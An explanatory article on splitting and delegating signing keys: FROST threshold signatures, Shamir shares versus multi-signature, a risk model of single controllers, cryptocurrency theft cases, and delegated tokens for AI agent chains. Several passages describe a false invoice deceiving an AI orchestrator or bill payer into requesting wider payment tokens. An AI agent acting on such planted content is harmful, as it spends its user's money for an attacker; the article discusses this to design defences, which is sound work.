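A single signer with the key 42 and the random number 41 would get 41 + 5 × 42 = 251, which is also 57 modulo 97. The two participants have therefore produced the same signature, although neither has seen the other's share. Each participant's random number hides their share, because nobody can work out the share 25 from 86 without knowing the random number 30.

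FROST, which Connolly and colleagues specify, adds protection against forgery to this basic calculation. In the first of its two rounds, each signer draws two secret random numbers and publishes a commitment to each. In the second, a coordinator sends the signers the message and all the commitments, and each signer returns a part of the signature. To compute it, each signer multiplies one of their random numbers by a factor that depends on the message and everyone's commitments, so an attacker can't reuse that part of the signature for a different message or group. Signers must delete the random numbers afterwards, since using them twice can let other participants recover the key.

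The coordinator chooses the signers, passes messages between them and adds up the results, but holds no secrets. An attacker who controls the coordinator and all but one of the required signers still cannot forge a signature. But the coordinator also supplies the message to be signed, so if the signers sign whatever arrives, whoever controls the coordinator can get any signature they like without stealing any shares. Connolly and colleagues therefore recommend that signers check each message first. In a digital currency system, for instance, they could check that the relevant people intended the transaction.

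FROST doesn't require distributed key generation. Its specification covers only signing, and describes using a dealer as one way to create the shares. A group that uses a dealer doesn't have to recombine the key to sign, but it still has to trust that the dealer deleted the key. The shares are also still Shamir shares, so anyone who gathers two of the three in the example can compute the key, 42, and sign alone.

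Anyone can check a FROST signature as if a single signer had made it, and with suitable settings existing software can do so unchanged. This makes adoption easier, but the signature does not record who took part. The FROST specification is informational, not a formal standard. According to *Thetacrypt* (2025), the US standards institute NIST has a project to standardise threshold methods more generally.

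### Separate keys from the start

A multi-signature account has no single key to divide. Its rule lists several public keys and says how many of their owners must sign. Bitcoin supports such rules directly, and the network rejects a payment with too few valid signatures. Under a two-of-three rule, Ana could make one key on her phone and another on a small hardware device, while her sister makes the third at home. Nobody deals and nobody recombines. (The keys have to be separate in origin as well: if all three derive from one seed, a thief who finds the seed has all three.)

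In March 2014, Bitcoin developers discussed a proposal to standardise Shamir's method for splitting Bitcoin keys. Garzik (2014), in *Presenting a BIP for Shamir's Secret Sharing of Bitcoin private keys*, objected that the method was "much more coarse-grained" than multi-signature. Holders who rebuild a key to make one payment can use it to make any other payment it controls, so they would need extra policies, such as never using the same key again. With multi-signature, each holder's approval covers one transaction.

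Suppose three directors want to pay a $5,000 invoice from an account containing $1 million. If they combine their shares on a laptop infected with malware, a thief can steal the whole key and spend the full $1 million. If they instead each sign the payment on their own device and a thief copies the signatures, he can at most send the same $5,000 to the same recipient. Garzik's objection applies to rebuilding the key, not to dividing it. A FROST signature also covers a single message, and the signers produce it without combining their shares.

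Multi-signature needs a system that counts the signatures and enforces the rule about how many are required. The Bitcoin network does this, and nobody can change the rule for coins already in the account. A bank can also require two people's approval, but its own staff run the software that counts the approvals, so someone there who can edit the rule can bypass it without either person's key.

### Shamir shares or multi-signature?

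Bitcoin Wiki says that Shamir's method has "almost no valid use" in Bitcoin by itself. It argues that rebuilding the key exposes it to malware or to a dishonest person at the device, which are usually the main threats. If the device is clean and the user honest, the user may as well leave the whole key there instead of splitting it. The wiki recommends copying each key to protect against loss and using multi-signature to protect against theft. It accepts Shamir's method as a component inside larger protocols, where the user never handles a share.

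Casa, a company that sells multi-signature custody to Bitcoin owners, agrees. It has an obvious interest in the answer, and its article is not independent of the wiki, since some of the wording is nearly the same. The article does contain further arguments, and they vary in strength:

- *Revocation.* Casa says that to replace one share, the holders must rebuild the key and divide it again. Many products may work like this, but the method of Herzberg and colleagues replaces shares without rebuilding anything. Casa is right that every holder has to take part. In a multi-signature arrangement, the owner can swap one lost key and keep the others, though this means setting up a new account and presumably moving the money.
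- *False shares.* Casa objects that holders of plain Shamir shares cannot check them, and acknowledges that verifiable sharing fixes this.
- *Audit.* A rebuilt key leaves no sign of whose shares went into it, while a Bitcoin multi-signature payment records which keys signed. This objection stands, and it applies to FROST signatures as well.

Casa concedes that threshold Schnorr signatures could remove the need for a single device to create or rebuild the key, but considers them hard to implement well.

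Blockchain Commons (2026), a non-profit that publishes its own version of Shamir's method, replies that people who keep their own keys are more likely to lose them than to have them stolen. It cites the man in Wales whose hard drive, holding Bitcoin now worth hundreds of millions of dollars, went to a rubbish dump. It agrees that rebuilding a key is "very dangerous" and that multi-signature is the best practice. But it calls its own recommended multi-signature arrangement a huge pain, acknowledges that few people use it, and suggests shares for everyone else.

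Counting what can go wrong supports this, even when one person owns all the shares and keeps them in different places:

| How the owner keeps the key | How many they can lose | How many a thief can take and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0 | 0 |
| Three copies | 2 | 0 |
| Three shares, threshold two | 1 | 1 |
| Five shares, threshold three | 2 | 2 |

With the scheme in the last row, if a fire destroys two shares and a burglar copies two of the remaining three, the owner can still recover the key but the burglar can't. Shamir had this use in mind when he recommended making the number of shares one less than twice the threshold.

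A clean device can still burn or get lost, and the wiki's advice to leave the key on one doesn't account for this. The key's exposure also depends on how often the owner rebuilds it. The wiki and Casa are right that rebuilding it for every payment exposes it each time, but an owner who rebuilds it once, on a new device after the old one broke, exposes it only then. Shares also work for any secret, including a password for a service that doesn't support multi-signature.

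In practice the two sides are closer than they sound. Blockchain Commons recommends keeping two keys on hardware devices and a third on paper, divided into shares. Casa likewise thinks dividing one key of a multi-signature account among friends may be safe enough, because a failure there would not lose the money.

### When one administrator runs every participant

An owner who hides three shares of a key in three houses controls all of them, but dividing the key still helps protect it against a fire or a burglar. Similarly, when a company divides a key among three servers run by one administrator, each method of division offers some protection, but none keeps the key from the administrator.

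| Method | What it still protects against | What the administrator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Shamir shares | Loss of some shares, or theft of fewer than the threshold | Read enough shares and rebuild the key |
| Verifiable sharing | Damaged shares and honest mistakes by the dealer | Rebuild the key from shares that pass every check |
| Periodic refreshing | An outsider who breaks into one server at a time over months | Copy enough shares within one period |
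| Distributed key generation | A break-in at the machine that would otherwise have made the key | Install software that reports each server's share |
| Threshold signatures | Malware on fewer servers than the threshold | Order enough servers to sign, or copy their shares |
| Multi-signature | Malware on fewer devices than the rule requires | Sign with enough of the keys |

Splitting a key protects it better when the participants differ from each other, even inside one machine. *A Touch of Evil* (2017) describes a security device built from several chips, any of which the manufacturer or someone in the supply chain may have sabotaged. The chips generate a key together, and all of them must take part to use it. No single chip ever has the whole key, so a hidden flaw in one doesn't reveal it. The design protects against sabotaged chips, not against the device's single owner, who can use the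 key at will. Three identical servers with the same software and password would give much less protection, because an attacker who finds a way into one can use it on the others.

If Ana's master login is a password, the company can store it in shares, but the orchestrator would have to rebuild it each time it issues a token, because the mail service and the bank accept only the whole password. Suppose instead that the services accept tokens signed with a key, and that the company divides this key among three servers, any two of which can sign together using FROST.

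Once the key is split into shares, a thief who breaks into only one server cannot issue a token. This improves on the present arrangement, in which the orchestrator alone holds the login. A thief who breaks into two servers can still compute the key and issue any token he wants, but refreshing the shares every week forces him to break into both in the same week.

A dishonest company, or an attacker who takes over its administrator account, can use the account to change the software on all three servers without breaking into each one. Neither has to rebuild the key, because the servers will sign on request, and the resulting tokens look exactly like ordinary ones.

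Deceiving the orchestrator requires even less of an attacker. If a false invoice leads it to request a wider payment token, two servers that sign every well-formed request will supply the token, and the money will be lost even though every share stays secret. A second signer would help only if it checked the request against something the invoice's author could not influence, such as a limit that Ana set herself.

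## How one controller changes the odds of a breach

Ana's company could divide its signing key among several servers and still lose everything through one administrator. How much the division helps depends on how likely thieves are to collect enough shares, and how likely someone is to take over or misuse the position that controls all of them. A small model can compare the two probabilities using illustrative numbers, which nobody has measured for a real system.

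### A divided key

Suppose a company divides a key into n = 5 shares, and any t = 3 of them can sign. In a given year, a thief steals each share with probability p, and the theft of one share makes the theft of another no more likely. The chance B that he gets at least t shares follows from the binomial formula, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k shares from n:

B = sum, for k from t to n, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

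With p = 0.05, the chance that exactly three shares are stolen is about 0.00113. Four or five thefts add 0.00003, so B is about 0.0012. A single key with the same 5% chance of theft is about 43 times as likely to be stolen as the split key.

Now add a controller who can use the whole key, and let q be the probability that this controller fails during the year. If the controller fails, the key is lost whatever happens to the shares. Otherwise the thief still needs three shares:

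total risk = q + (1 − q)B

With q = 0.02, the total is about 0.021. Among 100,000 such companies, the controller fails in 2,000, and a thief collects three shares in about 113 of the other 98,000. Dividing the key has almost eliminated breaches from stolen shares, but controller failures are as common as before.

With q = 0.05, the total is about 0.051, slightly worse than one key with a 5% chance of theft. The two risks are equal when q is about 0.049.

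That comparison assumes that the undivided key has no controller apart from its holder. If the same administrator could also use the undivided key, its risk would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 0.069, and dividing it would help. Dividing a key increases the risk only when it adds a new controller. For example, an owner who moves a key from her own laptop to five servers run by a custody firm exchanges the risk of losing the laptop for the risk that the firm fails.

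Raising the threshold doesn't get around the problem:

| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that a thief gets enough (B) | Total risk if q = 0.02 | Total risk if q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2262 | 0.2417 | 0.2649 |
| 2 | 0.0226 | 0.0421 | 0.0715 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0211 | 0.0511 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.02003 | 0.05003 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.0200003 | 0.0500003 |

The total cannot fall below q, because (1 − q)B cannot be negative. Once B is much smaller than q, securing the shares further barely lowers the total. If the company with a threshold of three and a q of 0.02 halves the chance of theft for every share, its total risk falls from 0.0211 to 0.0201. If it halves q instead, the total falls to 0.0111.

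### Separate tokens

Tokens that each grant limited authority need a different calculation, because a thief with one token can already do some harm. The natural measure is expected loss, the average loss over many years or many similar systems. Let V be the value of everything the full key controls.

Suppose five agents each hold a copy of the full key to assets worth V, and a thief independently has a 0.05 probability of robbing each one. He gets the key if he robs any of them, which has probability 1 − 0.95⁵, so the expected loss is about 0.226V. If each agent instead holds a token for a separate fifth of the value, the expected loss is 5 × 0.05 × V/5 = 0.05V.

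A controller with the full key adds the same term as before:

| What each of the five agents holds | Expected loss without a controller | Expected loss if q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| The full key | 0.226V | 0.242V |
| A token for a separate fifth | 0.05V | 0.069V |

Here too, q sets a floor, so the expected loss would be 0.02V even if no thief ever robbed an agent. Narrow tokens still remove about 71% of the expected loss in this example, because the agents were by far the larger risk. The objection that the controller can do everything anyway is therefore misleading about the average year, although it is true of the worst one.

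One agent with one full key also has an expected loss of 0.05V, so in this model using five narrow tokens doesn't lower the expected loss. It makes losses smaller and more frequent. The chance of some loss rises from 0.05 to 0.226, but the chance of losing everything through the agents falls from 0.05 to about 0.0000003. The model also assumes that the fifths are separate. If one token helps its holder get around the limits of another, as when a mail token exposes the bank's confirmation codes, losing both tokens means losing more than two fifths of V.

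### What counts as a failure of the controller

The model uses one number, q, to cover several events that don't behave alike. An attacker who takes over the controller gets the full value, as does a controller that turns dishonest. But the chance that a controller turns dishonest depends on the people involved and what they could gain, so it may rise with V. A firm that would never steal $10,000 from its customers might be tempted by $100 million.

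Deception often costs less than V. If a false invoice for $5,000 has a 10% chance of fooling Ana's orchestrator, and the orchestrator pays with the master login, the expected loss is $500. If the orchestrator can pay only through the bill payer, which has a $200 limit, the sender does better to ask for an amount under that limit, such as $150. At the same 10% chance, the expected loss is then $15.

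### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers have long dealt with the same problem in machinery. A power plant may have several backup generators so that one breakdown does no harm. If the generators fail independently, the chance that all fail together is tiny. But generators in the same basement can all flood at once, as most of those at Fukushima Daiichi did in the 2011 tsunami. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables parts that were supposed to back each other up.

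A standard shortcut, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fixed fraction β of each part's failures comes from causes that strike every part together. Applied to the five shares, it gives:

risk = βp + (1 − βp)B′

where B′ is the binomial chance recalculated with the remaining, independent thefts. If β is 0.1, the shared causes have a probability of 0.005 and the risk is about 0.0058. That is five times the original 0.0012, although each share is as safe as before and there is still no controller. The formula has the same shape as the one for q, since a controller is a common cause with access to every share.

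Shared causes of theft affect each way of splitting differently. With a threshold, they raise the expected loss, because a single unlikely event can take several keys. With separate fifths, they leave the expected loss at 0.05V but make a total loss far more likely. With five copies of the full key, they lower the expected loss, which falls from 0.226V to 0.05V if all five thefts always happen together. A thief needs only one copy, so the owner is better off if the thefts happen together than if they happen separately.

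Separate keys can share a cause of failure that arises long before anyone creates them. In *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets*, White describes thefts from more than 300 wallets kept on Ledger devices, which store cryptocurrency keys offline. Ledger said that the devices appeared to come from one reseller in Southeast Asia and that at least one contained an unauthorised implant. Researchers who took affected devices apart found an added chip and antenna, which captured each wallet's recovery words and sent them to the thief over a mobile network. If an owner had bought three such devices for a two-of-three account, the same tampering would have exposed all three keys.

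### How many machines, and how many people

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2017) distinguished three kinds of decentralisation in *The meaning of decentralization*, and the distinction helps in choosing n. Architectural decentralisation concerns how many physical computers make up a system and how many can fail at once without stopping it. Political decentralisation concerns how many people or organisations ultimately control those computers. Logical decentralisation concerns the system's interface and data structures, and matters less here. The essay, which also appeared as FEE's *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*, treats the three as largely independent.

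The binomial formula is often used with the number of servers (the architectural number) when it needs the number of administrators who control them (the political number). With five servers under five administrators, a thief has to succeed five times. If one administrator controls all five, a thief who attacks the servers still has to break into each one, but a thief who goes after the administrator has to succeed only once.

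In a reply, a16z's *The Four Horsemen of Centralization* argued that "decentralisation" should refer only to the distribution of power, and that "redundant" and "fault tolerant" better describe a system with many machines. This usage helps when judging the safety of a key, because people are unlikely to mistake redundant servers for independent ones. Buterin's version also includes the number of machines, which still matters for fires and single break-ins.

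Four large cryptocurrency thefts show that a system may have fewer parties who can fail separately than it has servers or signers. Cryptocurrency is an unusually good source of cases because anyone can follow the stolen coins on a public ledger and companies often publish accounts of what went wrong. Most of these accounts come from the victims, who have reasons to present themselves well.

### Every server in one person's account

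Multichain, which ran a service for moving assets between blockchains, divided its signing keys among several servers by multi-party computation (MPC), which includes threshold signatures. On 21 May 2023, Chinese police took its chief executive, known as Zhaojun, from his home. According to a statement from the team, quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023), the MPC server operators then found that their access keys no longer worked. All the servers "were actually running under Zhaojun's personal cloud server account", which nobody else on the team could log in to.

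This case illustrates q. In Buterin's terms, the system had several machines and one controller. Whoever could use the cloud account could presumably reach all the servers, so having several offered little protection against that person. The operators had looked like separate participants, but they had access only as long as the account's controller allowed it.

The reports disagree about how much money left, and about who moved it:

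- CryptoRank's *Multichain Confirms CEO Arrest, Ceases Operations* points to a figure of $126 million from PeckShield, a blockchain security firm.
- Blockworks' *Multichain* gives "over $130 million" and holds Zhaojun and his sister responsible.
- The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China* has $220 million in the sister's hands, as does Crowdfund Insider's headline.

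Web3 is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* follows the team's statement and distinguishes two transfers. On 6 and 7 July, an unknown party moved about $130 million in what the team called an "abnormal" transfer. On 9 and 10 July, the CEO's sister moved about $107 million more to wallets she controlled, which the team described as an attempt to preserve the assets. Police arrested her on 13 July.

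The $126 million and $130 million figures therefore seem to be two valuations of the first transfer. The two transfers add up to about $237 million, so the $220 million figure may be a rough total that headlines attributed entirely to the sister. If the team's version of events is correct, she moved less than half of the money, and Blockworks was wrong to blame her and Zhaojun for the first transfer.

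The team's statement doesn't establish whether the first transfer was a break-in or a misuse of legitimate access. Police had taken Zhaojun's computers, phones, hardware wallets and recovery phrases, and his sister had let the team use credentials stored on his home computer, so several people might have been able to reach the account. The team also had an interest in stressing how little control it had.

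A single controller can expose a system to loss of access as well as theft. The model leaves out loss of access, which Multichain also suffered. A threshold is supposed to keep a system working when some servers fail, but the team couldn't use any of its servers once it lost the person with the account.

### Five signatures through one company

The Ronin network was built for the video game Axie Infinity. Its bridge held assets that players had moved from Ethereum. Nine validators, the servers that approve deposits and withdrawals, ran the bridge, and five had to sign each withdrawal. On 23 March 2022, an attacker stole roughly $625 million by forging withdrawals of 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital coin pegged to the dollar. Ronin's operators discovered the theft six days later, after a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether.

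Ronin's *Community Alert* confirms the stolen amounts, the five-of-nine rule and the use of stolen private keys. Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* quotes an announcement by Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, that the attacker took control of four of its validators and one run by Axie DAO, an associated organisation. ForkLog reported that the later postmortem traced the entry to a phishing attack on one Sky Mavis employee.

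The attackers had four signatures and got the fifth they needed through an old permission. ITPro's *Cyber attackers' NFT blockchain heist nets hundreds of millions in stolen cryptocurrency* reports that Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to use its validator in November 2021. PhantomLayer's *The Ronin Bridge and the Limits of Distributed Keys* adds that this arrangement was meant as temporary help during heavy traffic and ended in December, but that nobody revoked the permission.

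The model can show how much each of these decisions raised the odds of a breach. For illustration, we again assume that an attacker has a 0.05 probability of breaking into any one independent party.

| Arrangement of the nine validators | Chance that the attacker gets five signatures |
|---|---|
| Nine independent operators | About 1 in 30,000 |
| One company runs four, and five others are independent | About 1 in 90 |
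| The same, but the company can also sign for one of the five | About 1 in 20 |

In the second row, the attacker must break into the company (0.05) and at least one of the five others (0.226), so the chance of a breach is 0.0113. In the third, breaking into the company is enough. The unrevoked permission therefore raised the chance of a breach to 1 in 20, about what it would have been with one validator instead of nine.

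Ronin began as a case of correlated shares, which belongs in B, and became a case of q. Sky Mavis was not meant to control the bridge, but its four keys and a permission made it a controller in practice. A list of validator owners would have shown two parties, but not that one of them could act alone.

### Several signers and one screen

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025 without anyone stealing its signers' keys. It kept the money in a cold wallet, which is meant to stay offline when not in use. The wallet was a smart contract, a program stored on the Ethereum blockchain, and several authorised people had to approve each transaction. They did so through Safe{Wallet}, a web interface made by another company, Safe.

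NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* describes how attackers used a developer's machine to insert malicious code into the interface. The application worked normally except when Bybit was about to execute a transaction. The signers then saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the request they approved gave the attackers control of the wallet's contract.

Separate investigations support this account. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) describes an interim report by the security firm Sygnia, published by Bybit, that traced the script to a Safe developer's machine and linked the theft to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. DL News reported that a second firm, Verichains, reached the same conclusions. Safe's own preliminary report also traced the breach to a developer's laptop. CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation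 reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack* explains that the attackers used tokens from active sessions to get past the extra login checks on Safe's Amazon cloud account.

In the model, a web page that all the signers rely on is a common cause that works by deception. Suppose a false request has a 10% chance of fooling any one signer, and three must approve. If they check the request independently, the chance of fooling all three is 0.1%. If all three rely on the same web page and have no other way to see what they are signing, a request that fools one will probably fool the others, so the chance is close to 10%. Adding more signers who look at the same page barely lowers it. The threshold still protects against theft, because a thief has to steal each key separately.

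The Bybit loss also shows the limits of an advantage Garzik claimed for multi-signature, that each approval covers only one transaction. The Bybit approvals did cover only one transaction, but that transaction changed who controlled the wallet. Approving even one transaction can therefore give away root control if the transaction changes who holds it.

Safe held none of Bybit's keys and could not have moved the money alone, so anyone counting the parties with permission over the wallet would have left it out. But someone with access to Safe's code chose what the signers saw and so gained authority over what they signed.

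### A service that signs on request

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, another exchange, in what was probably the largest cryptocurrency theft at the time. The first statement, Binance's *Security Incident Update*, said the next day that an attacker had probably used an engineer's laptop to reach a service container (a packaged program running on the company's servers) and submit withdrawals from there. Binance found no evidence that any private key had leaked.

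A fuller report followed on 3 November. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* give the sequence:

1. In June, an engineer who ran servers for the wallet team installed a tampered copy of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned his role and his colleagues' names.
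2. In September, a false recruiter persuaded a different engineer to download a test assignment to his work computer. It contained malware that the company's security software missed.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two more people: the wallet engineer from June and a wallet software developer.
4. The wallet engineer's computer held a token that allowed him to deploy containers. On 29 October, the attackers logged in to the developer's machine, used the stolen credentials to deploy a container, and ran a script that gave them access to the service that signs for Binance's wallets.

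Ethereum's EIP-7702 mechanism lets an account delegate some of its rights to a smart contract without revealing its private key. The attackers had the signing service give their own contract rights over one of Binance's hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet. Over four minutes that evening, other hot wallets also sent out large amounts of three other currencies, including 233 million XRP from five wallets.

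This is another case of q, by a different route from Multichain's. The thieves never needed to see a key, so it made no difference whether the keys behind the service were whole or in shares. The deployment token also shows how far permission and authority can diverge. It permitted an engineer to start programs, but through the signing service it also gave authority over billions of dollars.

The Binance case also shows that q depends on every route into the controller, not just on one person's mistakes. A large controller has many employees, machines and internal tools, and several of them may lead to the same signing service. If there are 20 such routes and each has a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 0.02, the value of q used above. Adding servers to hold shares can raise q if it gives more administrators access. Changpeng Zhao,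 a co-founder of Binance, wrote that the attackers appeared to have targeted hundreds of employees and systems and compromised only a few. Binance said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks earlier in the year.

The company's findings are preliminary, and it expects independent reviewers to examine them. Binance called the software from the false interview "0-day malware", which suggests an attack that no one could have anticipated. Will Dormann, a vulnerability analyst, objected that two employees had simply been persuaded to run malware that the company's protection failed to detect. The difference matters for q because a company has more control over what its engineers may install than over flaws nobody knows of. The FBI attributed the theft to the North Korean group it also blamed for the Bybit theft.

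### Working backwards from a breach

The model can also help identify the cause of a breach. Suppose someone has misused the key from the first example, with a threshold of three out of five and a q of 0.02, and nobody knows how. The chance that the controller failed is 0.02 ÷ 0.0211, or about 95%. A better threshold strengthens this inference because it makes independent thefts a less likely explanation.

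The four cases don't show that thresholds are ineffective, because all four are breaches, and a system with a good threshold is breached mainly through its controller or some other shared cause. When a burglar steals one share of a five-part key and can't use it, the theft seldom makes the news. Reports of breaches therefore can't give values for p and q or show how many thefts the thresholds prevented.

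Calculating the odds of independent thefts can show where to look for the cause of a breach. In *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*, White describes a theft from Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies across blockchains. Its signing key was divided among 150 validators, any 100 of whom could sign, and they replaced it every three days. Someone nevertheless used the key to sign away about $12 million. If each validator independently had a 5% chance of losing its share, the chance of a thief collecting 100 shares would be less than 1 in 10⁹⁰. Even at 50% per validator, it would be only about 1 in 37,000.

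Separate break-ins are therefore a very poor explanation. Better ones would be a fault in software that all the validators run, or a moment when the whole key existed in one place. Chainflip told the attacker that it had identified "the mechanism of key exposure" and prevented a repeat, but White noted that it had not published its findings.

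## Chains of delegated tokens and the key that anchors them

In every arrangement so far, Ana's orchestrator has needed the master login or a signing key to issue a token. With some token formats, anyone who has a token can derive a narrower one and pass it on without contacting the service or using the root. Repeated derivation produces a delegation chain, a sequence of tokens that leads back to one made with the root key. Each step is an attenuation, meaning that the new token permits no more than the old one. A facet limits access in the same way between objects in one program.

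### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token of this kind for web services. These tokens, called macaroons, rely on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a message. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right code for a new message or work back from a code to the key.

Suppose Ana's bank has a secret root key K and makes a macaroon for her orchestrator. The bank chooses an identifier and adds two restrictions, which Birgisson and colleagues call caveats:

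s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "action = pay")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount ≤ $500")

The orchestrator receives the identifier, the text of both restrictions and the last code, s₂, but not K, s₀ or s₁. To make a narrower token for the bill payer, it adds a restriction of its own:

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "amount ≤ $200")

It then passes on the identifier, the three restrictions and s₃, and keeps s₂ to itself. When the bill payer presents this macaroon, the bank recomputes all four codes from K and compares the last with s₃. If they match, it checks the request against every restriction. A $450 payment is under the $500 limit but over the $200 limit, so the bank refuses it.

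The bill payer cannot remove the $200 limit, because a macaroon without it must end in s₂, and the bill payer has only s₃, from which s₂ cannot be computed. Changing "$200" to "$900" fails too, because the bank would then compute a different final code. The bill payer can add a restriction by using s₃ as the key for the next code, but adding "amount ≤ $1,000" would have no effect, because every restriction must hold.

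A restriction can also limit when or from where someone uses the macaroon, or require fresh proof from another service. Birgisson and colleagues describe a user who emails a link to a private photo stored at one service. The link works only for logged-in members of a group at a second, unrelated service. Each recipient must get proof of membership from the second service and present it with the link, so intercepting the email is not enough to open the photo.

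The drawback is that a service needs the root key K to check a macaroon, and anyone with K can also make one. They can choose a new identifier and compute HMAC(K, identifier) to get a valid macaroon with no restrictions. This does little harm when the bank checks only its own macaroons, because the bank can already move Ana's money. But suppose the company wanted one chain that worked at the mail service, the calendar and the bank. It would have to give all three the same root key, and a thief who broke into the calendar could then make payment tokens.

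Birgisson and colleagues acknowledged this disadvantage and outlined a public-key variant. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) rejects macaroons for chains of AI agents for the same reason. Separate root keys for the three services would contain the damage, but the orchestrator would then need a macaroon from each.

### Biscuit's public keys

Biscuit, a later format based on macaroons, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures, which the holder of a private key makes and anyone with the public key can check. A Biscuit token consists of blocks:

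1. The issuer writes a first block that contains the token's rights and a newly made public key. It signs this block with the root private key, and attaches the private key that matches the new public key.
2. To narrow the token, its holder writes another block, containing the restriction and another new public key. The holder signs this block with the attached private key, then replaces that key with the newest one.
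3. The service checks the first block with the root public key and each later block with the public key in the block before it. It also checks that the attached private key matches the newest public key.

In the source code of *biscuit-auth 6.0.0*, a Rust version of Biscuit, each block contains a signature and the next public key, and the proof at the end can hold the next private key.

As with a macaroon, a recipient cannot remove the last restriction, because that would require a private key which the previous holder did not pass on. Any service that can check a macaroon can also mint one, but here the mail service, the calendar and the bank can all check the same chain with the root public key, and a thief who steals that key from the calendar cannot mint anything. Only the holder of the root private key can mint tokens, and that holder's power is the same as it would be with macaroons.

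### Attenuating Authorization Tokens

Anyone who copies an ordinary macaroon or Biscuit can usually use it. This is a problem for AI agents, whose tokens may pass through messages and logs that other programs read. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a format that also ties each token to a key belonging to its holder. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The IETF has not formally endorsed the current version, dated 15 June 2026. Niyikiza's company, Tenuo, provides an implementation.

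An Attenuating Authorization Token, or AAT, lists the tools an agent may call and the values it may supply to them. It also contains the holder's public key. The holder can derive a child token for another agent and sign it with the matching private key. Niyikiza calls the first token in a chain the root token and the party that signs it the root issuer. The root, in the sense used so far, is the root issuer's private key. Six rules, which the draft calls invariants, govern every chain:

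| Invariant | What must hold |
|---|---|
| I1. Delegation authority | The holder of the parent token signed the child token. |
| I2. Depth | The child is exactly one step deeper than its parent, and within a maximum depth that nobody further down can raise. |
| I3. Lifetime | The child expires no later than its parent. |
| I4. Capability | The child permits only tools that its parent permits, with limits at least as strict. |
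| I5. Linkage | The child contains a hash of its parent, which is a short fingerprint of the parent's exact contents. |
| I6. Possession | The agent making a request signs it with the private key that matches the last token. |

I4 requires that C(child) ⊆ C(parent), where C(T) is the set of tool calls that a token T permits. No token in the chain can therefore permit a call that the root token does not.

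A macaroon can carry any restriction the service understands. An AAT uses a fixed set of limits, such as an exact value, a numerical range or a list of allowed values, so that any service can compare a child's limits with its parent's. A list of two allowed recipients can shrink to one, but it cannot become "anyone except the landlord", because that would admit strangers. Niyikiza describes I4 as the novel part, while the other five rely on well-established techniques. A model checker, a program that searches for rule violations, found none in cases with up to eight limits and eight values, but the formal verification is unfinished.

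### Ana's payment grant

Suppose Ana's company moves the root key to a separate root issuer and the bank trusts that issuer's public key. The orchestrator no longer holds the master login. At 2:00 pm it requests a root token to handle Ana's monthly bills and derives a token for the bill payer from it. The last column shows a third token, which the bill payer will try to make later.

| | Root token | Payment token | Attempted token |
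|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Root issuer | Orchestrator | Bill payer |
| Holder | Orchestrator | Bill payer | Bill payer, with a new key |
| Depth (maximum 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tools | Read mail, pay | Pay | Pay |
| Amount per payment | Up to $500 | Up to $200 | Up to $450 |
| Recipient | Electricity company, water company or landlord | Electricity company | Electricity company |
| Expiry | 3:00 pm | 2:10 pm | 2:10 pm |

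An ordinary payment of $120 to the electricity company works like this:

1. The bill payer signs a request that states the tool, the amount, the recipient, the time and a fresh identifier. It sends the request to the bank along with the root token and the payment token.
2. The bank checks the root token's signature with the issuer's public key. The root token contains the orchestrator's public key, which the bank uses to check the payment token.
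3. The bank compares the two tokens. The hash matches, the depth rises from 0 to 1, the payment token expires first, and its limits are stricter.
4. The bank checks the request itself. The payment token permits $120 to the electricity company.
5. The bank checks the bill payer's signature on the request and makes sure that it has not seen the identifier before.

The bank never needs to contact the root issuer. It does need to remember identifiers, because otherwise someone who copies a signed request could resend it for about a minute. Niyikiza requires this for payments and other irreversible actions.

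Suppose a false electricity bill for $450 deceives the bill payer. The payer's own token has a $200 limit, so it derives the attempted token shown in the table. That token's signature is genuine, its hash matches, and its depth and expiry are valid. The bank still refuses it because I4 does not allow the limit to rise from $200 to $450.

The bill payer might instead present the attempted token as a direct child of the root token, which allows up to $500. This fails I1 because the bill payer would need the orchestrator's private key to sign the attempted token. Changing the number in the payment token would invalidate the orchestrator's signature.

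Suppose the bank's payment function accepts a currency as well as an amount and a recipient. Neither token mentions currency, so the bank must also refuse any request that specifies one. Otherwise, the bill payer could send 200 Kuwaiti dinars, worth more than $600, without exceeding the limit of 200.

The other check is the hash, which ties each child token to one parent. The orchestrator might hold two similar root tokens, one for this month's bills and one for a house move, that both name the same key. Without the hash, a payment token derived from the first might pass every other check if someone presented it with the second. The payment token might then still work after the company cancelled the token for this month's bills.

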